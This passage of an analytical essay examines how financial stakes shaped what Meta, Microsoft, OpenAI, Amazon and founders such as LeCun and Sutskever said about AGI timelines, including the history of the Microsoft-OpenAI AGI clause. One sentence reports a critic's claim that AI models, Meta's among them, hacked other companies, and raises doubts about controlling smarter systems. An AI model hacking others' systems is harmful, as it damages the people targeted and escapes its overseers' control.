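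Some people who make these arguments have no models to sell. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best ..." but agreed with him that open-source AI is important, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). Lane added that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems, even fully open ones. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time, and advised the government to keep watching and be ready to act. Neither had Meta's commercial reasons, so their agreement with part of its position makes that part more credible.

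The argument about power is the most ambitious, and nearer AGI makes it more urgent. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He reasons the same way about hacking and business. PPC Land points out that these examples compare a monopoly with equal access and omit the likelier case, in which everyone has some access and a few have far more. Releasing weights does not distribute computing power, so a company with a thousand times as many machines can run a thousand times as many AI lawyers.

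Meta produces that middle case by releasing a good model to the public and withholding the weights of a better one. This may well be a sensible compromise, because it preserves much of the benefit to competition and research and limits what a malicious user can download. But it does much less to disperse power, because the strongest system stays under one company's control.

The power argument also depends on defense keeping up with attack. That is plausible in software, where the same model can find a flaw and write the repair, but less so in biology, where someone can release a pathogen before a vaccine has been tested. In the Inquirer's report, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a pause in advanced AI development, asks why, after AI models including Meta's hacked other companies, Meta thinks anyone could control something exponentially smarter. If nobody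 can, then giving everyone a copy does not leave people in charge. A defender of open weights can answer that today's models are nowhere near that point, but that answer depends on a forecast, and Zuckerberg can no longer forecast a long wait because he has predicted superintelligence in the next few years.

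## Contracts that turn on whether AGI has arrived

Meta's interest in the timing of AGI was indirect, because it depended on what lawmakers would do about open weights, but Microsoft's was written into a contract. From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI contained an AGI clause, a term under which rights or payments change once someone declares or verifies AGI. Satya Nadella played down AGI during those years, when Microsoft could have lost a great deal from a declaration. The terms changed three times, so one can compare what Microsoft's leaders said with what the company stood to lose at the time.

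### How the clause changed

| Terms agreed | Test for AGI | Who decided | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Any right to AGI technology |
| 2023 | Reportedly, the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board | Access to later models |
| October 2025 | Unpublished | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Revenue share, exclusivity, access to research methods |
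| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing |

The clause arose from OpenAI's need for money. Larger models required more computing power than a nonprofit could pay for, and OpenAI did not want to become a product company to raise the money. In its July 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft invested $1 billion. The deal excluded AGI, which stayed under the control of OpenAI's nonprofit board.

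Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge in May that the 36-page contract had become public as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, after almost seven years of being private. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", nearly the wording of the charter OpenAI published in 2018. "Most" could refer to jobs, tasks or wages, and a system that beats people at every desk job might still fall short if the count includes plumbing and nursing. Such questions were left to OpenAI's board. Fortune (2024) quoted the company's account of its structure, under which the board "determines when we've attained AGI" and Microsoft's licenses cover only technology that predates AGI.

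Microsoft's executives had few reservations about these terms in 2019, when industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. Microsoft's doubts about AGI made the clause acceptable, so the clause cannot have caused them, but signing it gave the company a financial reason to keep doubting.

By early 2023 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, and ChatGPT had made the clause seem more likely to matter. That year's agreement added the reported $100 billion profit test, known as "sufficient AGI". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes The Information's explanation that $100 billion was the most OpenAI's earliest investors could claim.

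The $100 billion test makes sense as protection for an investor, though it is an odd definition of intelligence. OpenAI capped its backers' returns at the time, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion. If most of the $100 billion belonged to Microsoft, the test meant that Microsoft would keep its access until the technology could repay it in full. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero, according to GeekWire. The companies could still have disputed whether the test was met, since a system needed only the *ability* to earn the money, and OpenAI could have tried to show that with a forecast.

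A declaration in this period would have hurt Microsoft badly. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that only OpenAI's board could declare AGI, after which Microsoft could keep using existing models but risked losing all later ones. Microsoft's Copilot products ran on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft could not easily have replaced them because the contract barred it from using OpenAI's research to build AGI itself. OpenAI would have benefited from an early declaration because it could then have sold its best technology elsewhere, while Microsoft was better off with a late one.

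Microsoft was able to renegotiate when OpenAI needed its consent to restructure the for-profit arm. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, citing The Information, reports that Microsoft withheld consent because it wanted the clause removed. The clause stayed but became much milder. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published on October 28, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI, and became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. According to testimony reported in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), the restructuring also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. Nolan (2025), in *Fortune*, judged that Microsoft kept most of what it valued and gained a large equity stake.

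Verification would still have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its position as the only cloud company selling direct access to the models. Microsoft would also have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran through 2030. OpenAI therefore still stood to gain from an early verdict, but it could no longer reach one alone. The panel was a limited improvement on a board that judged its own company. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that the companies had disclosed neither the panel's criteria nor its members.

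On February 27, 2026, when OpenAI announced new investors, Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. They abandoned both in the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on April 27. Those terms make Microsoft's license non-exclusive, end Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI, and continue OpenAI's payments to Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. Since then, neither company has gained or lost anything under the partnership based on whether AGI has arrived.

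### What one year was worth

Under the October 2025 terms, the amount Microsoft stood to lose from an early verdict that AGI had arrived was roughly OpenAI's revenue over the period of missed payments, multiplied by the percentage of revenue that OpenAI shared.

Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was 20 percent, according to The Information's *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal* (2026) and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report on the April terms. The Information calculated that the payments could have reached $135 billion through 2030, which implies $675 billion of revenue. If that covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, Microsoft's share averages $27 billion a year. If a panel had verified AGI one year earlier, it would have cost Microsoft about that much. For comparison, Microsoft's net income in the year to June 2025 was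 about $102 billion.

The date of verification matters because revenue would presumably have grown over those years. If it had grown by 50 percent a year and reached the same total, verification at the end of 2026 instead of 2027 would have cost Microsoft about $15 billion, its share for 2027. Verification at the end of 2029 instead of 2030 would have cost it about $52 billion, its share for 2030. These figures may be too high, because $135 billion was the most that OpenAI might have owed and depended on very fast growth. By May 2026, Nadella put everything Microsoft had collected through the relationship at roughly $9.5 billion (Quartz, 2026).

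Microsoft would have recovered some of the money as a shareholder. It owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after the restructuring, so about $7 billion of every $27 billion OpenAI kept would have belonged to Microsoft indirectly. Its stake was worth about $135 billion at the time and would have become more valuable as OpenAI's models improved.

Microsoft stood to gain from more capable models but to lose if a panel declared them AGI, so it was best off with extremely capable AI that nobody had certified. This incentive would encourage Microsoft to express enthusiasm about AI while doubting that it qualified as AGI, rather than to be skeptical of AI in general.

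The April settlement also offers weak evidence about when Microsoft expected AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) gives the reported cap, which OpenAI would reach after sharing $190 billion of revenue. On the projections above, Microsoft would have collected $38 billion under the old terms between mid-2027 and mid-2028. If only the revenue share had been at stake, a company certain that AGI was decades away should have rejected the cap, while one that expected a panel to verify AGI by 2028 would have benefited from it. But Microsoft may have accepted the cap because it doubted OpenAI's sales forecasts. It also stopped making payments of its own, and it owned shares in a company that could now sell through every cloud provider.

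### Nadella's growth test

Nadella made his best-known remark on the subject in a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025. He said it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to claim an AGI milestone for themselves, meaning that a developer can choose a test it is able to pass and then declare success. He proposed 10 percent economic growth as the benchmark instead, arguing that if AI really resembled the Industrial Revolution, it should produce growth on that scale.

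The older, harsher terms were still in force, so Microsoft would lose access to future models if OpenAI's board declared AGI. Nadella was dismissing the kind of announcement that would have triggered that loss and proposing a standard that OpenAI could not have met for years. The world economy has been growing at around 3 percent a year, and growth was nowhere near 10 percent even in 2026, when AI was resolving famous problems in mathematics.

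With his podcast remark, Nadella could warn OpenAI's board that Microsoft would contest a declaration of AGI, and he could reassure Microsoft's shareholders, who might otherwise have wondered what would happen to Copilot. Both benefits are plausible, but they are smaller than the total value of the contract, because the clause would have had the same legal effect whatever he said.

Nadella's reasoning is better than his conflict of interest might suggest. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. If machines could outperform people at most of that work, economic growth would be an obvious place to look for the effect, and growth figures are much harder for a laboratory to manipulate than a test score. But the test would detect AGI late, because companies take years to reorganize around a new technology, and shortages of chips or electricity could hold back a system that already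 met the definition. Microsoft also wanted AGI to be detected late.

Nadella also seems to have held the view in private. According to Futurism's summary of 2025 reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, he doubted that OpenAI or anyone else could achieve AGI, while Sam Altman believed OpenAI was close to being able to declare it. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources during a negotiation, and either side could have wanted that story told. Microsoft also pressed for the right to build AGI, which a negotiator who privately thought AGI was imminent would have had good reason to do.

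### Whether Microsoft's statements followed its contract

In March 2023, a team at Microsoft Research had already released *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on early experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4. It argued that the model could reasonably be seen as an early, still incomplete version of AGI. This claim hurt Microsoft's position because its license did not cover AGI, and Musk's lawyers later used it. The clause may have influenced Nadella's public remarks, but it did not stop Microsoft's researchers from publishing the paper.

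In December 2024, Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, disagreed with Altman's suggestion that existing hardware could achieve AGI. He told The Verge that AGI was plausible within two to five generations of chips, which he thought could take up to ten years. At the time, a contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build AGI.

The October 2025 deal removed that restriction. One report, *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, described Microsoft as a new entrant in the race. On November 6, nine days after the deal was announced, Suleyman introduced a Microsoft superintelligence team and published an essay on "humanist superintelligence", powerful AI that remains under human control and serves particular human purposes. In the same essay, he rejected the idea of a race to AGI. The contract almost certainly affected what Microsoft announced,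 since the company could hardly have launched such a team while the contract prevented the work. But the timing doesn't show that Suleyman's forecast changed that week.

Suleyman's forecast had become much shorter by February 2026, when he told the *Financial Times* that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks and that most white-collar computer work would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months. Apart from physical work, that is close to the definition in the 2019 contract. The panel clause was still in force, and Microsoft would have lost its revenue share if the panel had verified AGI, so in that respect his forecast went against his employer's interest. But he also had a new laboratory to staff and office software to sell, and a short timeline helps with both.

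Industry fashion probably explains Microsoft's preference for the word "superintelligence" at least as well as its contract with OpenAI does. Meta had adopted the same word in July 2025, and it had no AGI clause to avoid. Still, the contract gave Microsoft a possible motive. It tied payments to AGI but not to superintelligence, so an executive could promise superintelligence without helping OpenAI claim that AGI had arrived.

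Nadella's language changed less quickly. In a post at the end of 2025, two months after Microsoft became free to pursue AGI, he wrote mostly about putting AI to use, and argued that models' abilities had exceeded people's ability to benefit from them. This fits his growth test and shows no sudden change in his views. He defended the word "superintelligence" and described himself as "AGI-pilled" later in 2026, after the clause had ended.

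That sequence is what one would expect if the clause had been holding Nadella back. But models had also improved in the meantime, and he limited the later remark to the economy, so he may have thought the effects he had asked for were starting to appear. Someone who sincerely believed in the growth test would have moved in the same direction, though probably not because of a contract amendment in April.

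Suleyman and Nadella both worked for Microsoft, yet Suleyman gave a very short forecast for AGI while the company could still lose money under its contract if AGI arrived. The contract's AGI clause can explain some of what Microsoft announced and perhaps some of Nadella's tone, but it did not force the company to predict that AGI was far off.

### OpenAI's reasons to declare AGI and to deny it

OpenAI, by contrast, stood to gain from a declaration that AGI had arrived. A declaration would have released its future models from Microsoft's license under the early terms and ended the revenue share under the later ones. Even the threat of one was useful in negotiations. Altman's public statements in early 2025 suited this interest. That January he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it.

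A lawsuit by Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, gave the company a reason to say the reverse. Musk first sued in February 2024, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Part of his case was that GPT-4 already amounted to AGI, and that OpenAI was therefore handing Microsoft technology that belonged to the public. To defeat that argument, OpenAI had to maintain that GPT-4 was not AGI. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, did so in a memo to employees, writing that GPT-4 handled small tasks in many jobs while people still did vastly more of the economy's work. Kwon's standard was similar to Nadella's, and in this case it served OpenAI's interests.

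Kwon was right about GPT-4, which could not carry out long projects on its own. But OpenAI also had a financial interest in what it said about AGI. Calling its models AGI would have strengthened Musk's argument, and denying that AGI was near would have weakened its bargaining position with Microsoft. The safest public position was that AGI was coming soon but had not yet arrived. OpenAI took roughly that position throughout, but so did many people who had no contract with Microsoft and no lawsuit to defend.

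Musk had his own interest in the outcome because he ran xAI, a competitor. A ruling that OpenAI had already built AGI could have taken GPT-4 away from Microsoft and damaged OpenAI's main source of money. He withdrew the first suit in June 2024 and filed another in federal court that August. In its reply, OpenAI (2025) described AGI only as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", omitting the qualification about economically valuable work. The passage summarizes OpenAI's mission and should not be read as a contractual definition, but it shows how loosely even the parties to the dispute used the term.

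The verdict in Musk v. OpenAI did not settle whether any of OpenAI's models met the 2019 definition of AGI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that the trial was not a technical case and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail, according to The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom*. The question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. After three weeks, jurors found that Musk had waited too long to bring his claims, as The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) reported.

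The best evidence that the clause affected what a company said about AGI is OpenAI's decision not to publish a paper. OpenAI's five-step scale for progress toward AGI, which runs from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an entire organization, became public in July 2024. OpenAI placed itself near the second step. *Fortune* noted that this was convenient, because it suggested that the company was neither falling behind nor leaping ahead. OpenAI researchers had also written a longer internal paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause* describes the paper as a source of friction with Microsoft. Sources told WIRED that negotiations with Microsoft were part of the reason OpenAI held the paper back.

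OpenAI had good reasons not to publish a ranking of AI systems in the middle of that negotiation. Microsoft could have seen a high rating for OpenAI's models as preparation for a declaration that AGI had arrived, and could have cited a low rating to dispute one. A scale of levels also implies that AGI comes in degrees, and if it does, there is no obvious single moment for the contract to depend on. The account relies on unnamed sources and describes the negotiations as only one factor, but it is more direct than an inference from motive because it concerns a particular document and the reason for withholding it.

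In a March 2025 post, OpenAI said that it no longer saw AGI as one sudden moment and now regarded the first AGI as a point along a series of increasingly useful systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* examined this change. In August, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". Two months later, OpenAI signed an agreement under which payments worth billions would end if a panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. The Decoder found this hypocritical, but Altman and Nadella could reasonably think the term was too vague for science and still be bound by it in a contract from 2019. The criticism applies more strongly to the decision to keep the criteria secret, because if the companies believed that nobody agreed on what AGI meant, they had more reason to publish the definition they would use.

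Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred a more specific goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. This is easier to test than AGI, but they said they would define it when the time came, and letting the developer write the definition at the end brings back the problem Nadella complained about.

### Amazon's $35 billion

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due by the end of March and $35 billion to follow. According to many accounts, this is a second contract that depends on AGI, because Amazon must pay the $35 billion once OpenAI either goes public or achieves AGI.

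GeekWire found in public filings that an initial public offering by OpenAI would force Amazon to invest, but the filings don't show whether reaching AGI would do the same. The only other trigger is a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon has five business days to buy its remaining shares. Amazon redacted the milestone that defines this event. The Verge and others speculated that the milestone was AGI, but it could equally be a revenue target or a technical goal that nobody would call AGI. The commitment expires at the end of 2028, and Amazon can choose to invest earlier.

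Altman told CNBC on the day of the announcement, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal has no AGI clause. The remark is good evidence that Amazon's rights do not end at AGI, as Microsoft's once would have. But it does not literally rule out a payment triggered by AGI, so it makes the popular account less likely without disproving it.

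Even if the milestone turned out to be AGI, Amazon would have little reason to become a skeptic. Microsoft stood to lose something under its clause if AGI was declared, but Amazon would receive shares for its money. The share price was apparently fixed in February 2026, when investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new funding. If OpenAI really had built AGI, the shares would probably be worth far more than Amazon had agreed to pay. Amazon would lose only if it had to buy after a declaration that other investors did not believe.

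## Raising money for alternatives to language models

Under its contract, Microsoft stood to lose money if AGI arrived. Founders of startups that build alternatives to LLMs worry instead that investors will decide LLMs are enough. Since 2024, several of the best-known AI researchers have founded such companies, which have together raised roughly $10 billion.

### What an investor has to believe

An investor in a startup developing an alternative to LLMs has to believe that LLMs will stall or at least leave a large market open, that the startup's method won't stall too, and that it will pay off within the life of the fund. Venture capital funds usually have about ten years to return money to their backers.

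The chance of a payoff is the chance that all of these claims hold. Suppose an investor gives LLMs a 50 percent chance of stalling, the new method a 30 percent chance of working if they do, and a working method a 50 percent chance of paying off in time. The chance of all three is 7.5 percent. LeCun's startup, AMI Labs, sold about 23 percent of itself for $1.03 billion in March 2026. Investors with those estimates would break even on average only if success made the company worth about $60 billion, ignoring the return they would want for waiting. If they gave LLMs only a 25 percent chance of stalling, the company would have to be worth about $121 billion. These probabilities are invented, but the example shows why a founder would want to convince investors that LLMs are likely to stall.

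Doubt about AGI in general is much less useful for raising money than doubt about LLMs. Someone who thinks human-level AI is forty years away has little reason to fund any route to it. The best forecast for raising money is that LLMs will never reach human-level AI but the founder's own method could within five or ten years, which is a fairly short timeline.

Investors can sometimes make money without waiting for the technology to work. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the startup of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was worth $5 billion in September 2024 and about $30 billion the next year, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). It had no revenue at either date. An early investor profits if later investors are equally convinced, so founders have a reason to keep making their case in public after a funding round closes.

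Large backers also hedge. Nvidia has invested in both AMI Labs and SSI while selling chips to the companies that build LLMs. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, and 余 (2026) notes in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* that Nvidia's investment moved SSI onto Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia can gain from that switch even if SSI's research fails, so its investment is weak evidence that LLMs will stall.

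### The technical case for world models

LeCun described his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper dated June 27, 2022. He proposed building AI around a world model, a system that predicts the next state of its surroundings from their current state and a possible action. A robot with a good world model could try out many sequences of actions on the model and carry out only the one with the best predicted result.

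The hard part is choosing what to predict. A system that learns from video could try to predict every pixel of the next frame, but most of that detail is unpredictable and useless. A driver approaching a junction needs to know where the other cars will be, not how each leaf on a nearby tree will move.

LeCun's answer is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A neural network called an encoder turns the video so far into a list of numbers that summarizes it, and an encoder does the same for the video that follows. Another network, the predictor, estimates the later summary from the earlier one. Training reduces the distance between the predicted summary and the real one, so the encoders can omit the leaves and keep the cars. If the encoders produced the same numbers for every video, the predictions would always be perfect but useless. Researchers call this collapse, and they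 have to design the training so that the summaries still carry information.

An LLM uses each token it produces as part of the input for the next. LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that this makes errors accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of introducing an error the model can't recover from, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct 37 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts.

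The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. But models trained to reason can often notice and correct their mistakes, and AI agents now finish programming jobs that involve far more than 10,000 tokens. LeCun could reply that programming is a special case because a failed test reveals the error. That is a reasonable point about tasks without such feedback, but it is much narrower than the claim that LLMs are a dead end.

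His case about the physical world is stronger. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* describes a study in which Meta's V-JEPA, a model that learned from video, grasped physics much better than LLMs that also handle images, with far less training data. Such tests compare possible events with impossible ones, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and vanishes. V-JEPA's prediction error should jump at the impossible event, while an LLM has to answer in words, so the comparison may understate what the LLM has learned. The LLMs in the study are also now out of date.

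Later results are mixed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported JEPA's training target but showed that current models remained brittle. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports that on October 29 LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study arguing that a small model trained on good data represents the world better than an LLM 660 times its size. If correct, that would be a good reason to fund research on small models, but it wouldn't show that the larger model represents the world too poorly for most work. LeCun also has a company that depends on the study's conclusion.

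### The AMI Labs round

LeCun confirmed on November 18, 2025, that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. Smith (2025), in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*, reported that by December LeCun was in talks to raise €500 million (about $586 million) at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that the startup raised $1.03 billion, nearly twice that amount, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The valuation including the new money was therefore about $4.5 billion.

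Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment office led the round. Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota, the investor Mark Cuban and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested. The company had twelve employees at the time, according to heise's *World model instead of LLM*, so investors valued it at nearly $300 million per employee. They based that valuation on LeCun's reputation and an argument about where AI would go next.

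AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company, says on its website that real intelligence "does not start in language. It starts in the world." SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) reports that the site also rules out "generative approaches". AMI plans to sell to customers in manufacturing, biomedicine and robotics, and one suggested use is improving the design of aircraft parts. None of these customers needs AGI, so AMI could do well by selling them better software even if LLMs continued to improve at everything that involves text. But a $3.5 billion valuation for a company of twelve people is easier to justify if LLMs stall.

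AMI's leaders have been fairly careful about dates. LeCun told *Wired* that the first models would come quickly, while Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive, told the magazine that commercial uses could take years. Both statements suit a fund that can wait ten years. Before it had a product, AMI also had a partner in Nabla, a French company that makes software for doctors. LeBrun previously ran Nabla, which will get early access to AMI's models.

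When AMI announced the round, LeBrun joked that every company would soon call itself a world model company to raise money. In July 2026 he objected to using the term AGI and said that AMI did not chase labels, according to 商傳媒's *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026). The article suggests that this stance may be a way to present AMI as the science-first alternative. It also quotes an unnamed researcher who said that, for venture capitalists, AGI means whatever gets a company they have backed to a $10 billion valuation.

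AMI loses very little by rejecting the term AGI, because investors already associate the term with OpenAI and its rivals. LeBrun's joke is harder to explain by self-interest, because he was warning investors that his own company's label would soon mean little. But a warning about imitators also implies that AMI is the original.

### What LeCun said while he worked at Meta

LeCun made his main claims several years before his company existed. In his 2022 position paper, which lists his affiliation with Meta, he argued that making existing models larger would not be enough. That August, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in *Noema* that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. ChatGPT came out three months later, so he was not reacting to a rival's success.

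LeCun had more reason to play down LLMs in January 2023, when he said that the techniques behind ChatGPT were not particularly innovative. Meta had just failed twice with similar products. Fortune (2023) reported that its chatbot BlenderBot 3 was incoherent and sometimes offensive, and that Meta had withdrawn its demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. LeCun had promoted Galactica himself, so he was not hostile to every LLM. His comment about ChatGPT was convenient for Meta, but also consistent with the paper he had written before either product existed.

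Yann LeCun's skepticism about LLMs became awkward for Meta once Llama succeeded. In February 2023, the month Meta released the first Llama model, he called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. In May 2024, between the releases of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, he told students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on LLMs, even though Meta was trying to hire those students. In 2025 he said on the *Big Technology* podcast that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling LLMs, while Meta was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on computing power.

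There is some evidence that this hurt LeCun at Meta. In the summer of 2025, Meta put Alexandr Wang in charge of its AI work and turned further toward LLMs. LeCun told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that some people at Meta would have preferred him to stop saying publicly that LLMs were a dead end. *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’* (Ngo, 2026) reported that he also said in that interview that Wang had no research experience. LeCun had just lost an argument inside the company, so he is not a neutral witness to it. But his public statements from 2023 to 2025 are on record, and they did not follow Meta's product strategy.

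LeCun's doubts about LLMs hurt Meta's recruitment but helped its campaign in Washington against restrictions on open weights, so they were not purely statements against interest. They also served LeCun himself, who had designed JEPA and whose research group competed with Meta's LLM teams for computers and staff. His doubts predate AMI, so the company cannot be their origin, but the record shows no period when he lacked a professional stake in an alternative to LLMs.

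LeCun's timeline has changed more than his view of LLMs. In March 2024 he said that the abilities human-level AI would need were at least a decade away, and probably much more. That October he wrote that it would take "several years if not a decade", noted that Sam Altman's forecast of a few thousand days was about the same, and added that it could take much longer. In January 2025 he predicted at Davos that a new kind of AI would replace LLMs as the central component of AI systems within three to five years. He made this forecast, which was close to ideal for raising money, ten months before he left Meta.

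### What changed after he had a company

LeCun was attacking rivals' beliefs about risk before AMI existed, although his attacks have drawn more attention since. In 2025, while still at Meta, he wrote on Threads that Dario Amodei was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" for warning about AGI while working on it, or else had a superiority complex. He also called Amodei deluded about the power of current systems. The insults in LeCun's October 2026 interview with Forlini are no worse. In that interview, he also said that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruists. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, have seen much the same evidence and are deeply concerned about AI's risks. But LeCun already disagreed with them before AMI existed, so the company can't be the cause of their disagreement.

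LeCun's criticism of other laboratories' finances is new. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in a day as investors wondered whether American companies were overspending. LeCun, then a Meta executive, called the reaction "woefully unjustified", according to Windows Central's *Woefully unjustified*. His argument, which was useful to Meta, was that much of the money paid for running models for users and that those costs would rise as the models gained new abilities.

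By June 2026 LeCun was telling CNBC that AI companies were all losing money, that investors were paying for most people's use, and that there would be "a big bubble explosion" unless the companies raised prices or cut costs. eWeek's *LeCun Calls Musk’s xAI a ‘Failure’, Warns of AI Bubble Burst* (2026) reports that he also called Elon Musk's xAI "kind of a failure" because its founding team had left. He said he did not expect reliable, general-purpose AI agents until developers based them on world models. OpenAI and Anthropic were selling agents built on LLMs.

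LeCun had gone from defending the industry's spending to predicting a crash, and his interests had changed in the same direction. The two positions are closer than they look, because his 2025 post had also said that the real question was whether users would pay enough to justify the cost. Eighteen months later he was answering that question with more evidence, but his answer was still too sweeping. Anthropic's later securities filing showed an operating profit for the quarter in which he spoke and a loss in the next.

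Reporters immediately noticed LeCun's conflict of interest. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, pointed out that he was "also selling the alternative". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun warns AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic* added that a crash in LLM companies could send money toward his research or reduce investment across the whole market. The timing makes the favorable outcome a little more likely for AMI, because it had raised its billion dollars three months before and could survive a bad year for investment and hire researchers from companies that failed.

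He also still concedes a good deal to LLMs. Dina reported that at a Paris conference in July, he called them useful and said they handled sequences of symbols well. His claim that LLMs will not produce human-level intelligence is about as strong now as it was in *Noema* in 2022, and it could hardly have become stronger. The company seems to have changed what he talks about more than it changed what he believes about LLMs.

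### Four other founders

| Founder | Company | Money raised | Stated timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | Several years to a decade, perhaps much longer (2024) |
| Ilya Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence | More than $7 billion before Nvidia's 2026 investment | 5 to 20 years (2025) |
| François Chollet | Ndea | Undisclosed at launch | About 5 years (2025) |
| Fei-Fei Li | World Labs | About $1.2 billion | None; says she does not know what AGI means |
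| David Silver | Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | None in his 2025 essay on the subject |

Sutskever's record fits the self-interest theory better than LeCun's does. In March 2023, as OpenAI's chief scientist, he told Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token could be enough to surpass human performance, because a model that predicts well has to capture the reality behind the text. He left OpenAI in May 2024, co-founded SSI in June and raised $1 billion that September. In November he told Reuters that the gains from scaling up next-token training had leveled off. A year later he told Patel that current models generalize far worse than people do, and that a system able to learn like a human was 5 to 20 years away.

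He was confident about LLMs when his employer built them, and doubtful once he had a company that needed a different idea. But the evidence had also changed by late 2024, when several laboratories were reportedly getting less than they had hoped from larger training runs, and he knew more than almost anyone about the results of OpenAI's. As with Nadella, the dates alone are not enough to tell whether commercial interest or evidence changed his mind.

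Despite his doubts, Sutskever still wants much more computing power. SSI announced in July 2026 that Nvidia would invest in it, and it expects to have ten times as much computing power within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Press accounts put the investment at $5 billion. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). SSI had not published a notable model or a research paper. Nvidia invested after examining SSI's secret work, so the investment gives outsiders slightly stronger evidence about that work than SSI's valuation does, although Nvidia also gained a large customer. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that the product might be a language model. If so,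 Sutskever disagrees with the LLM companies about how to train such models, not about whether to build them.

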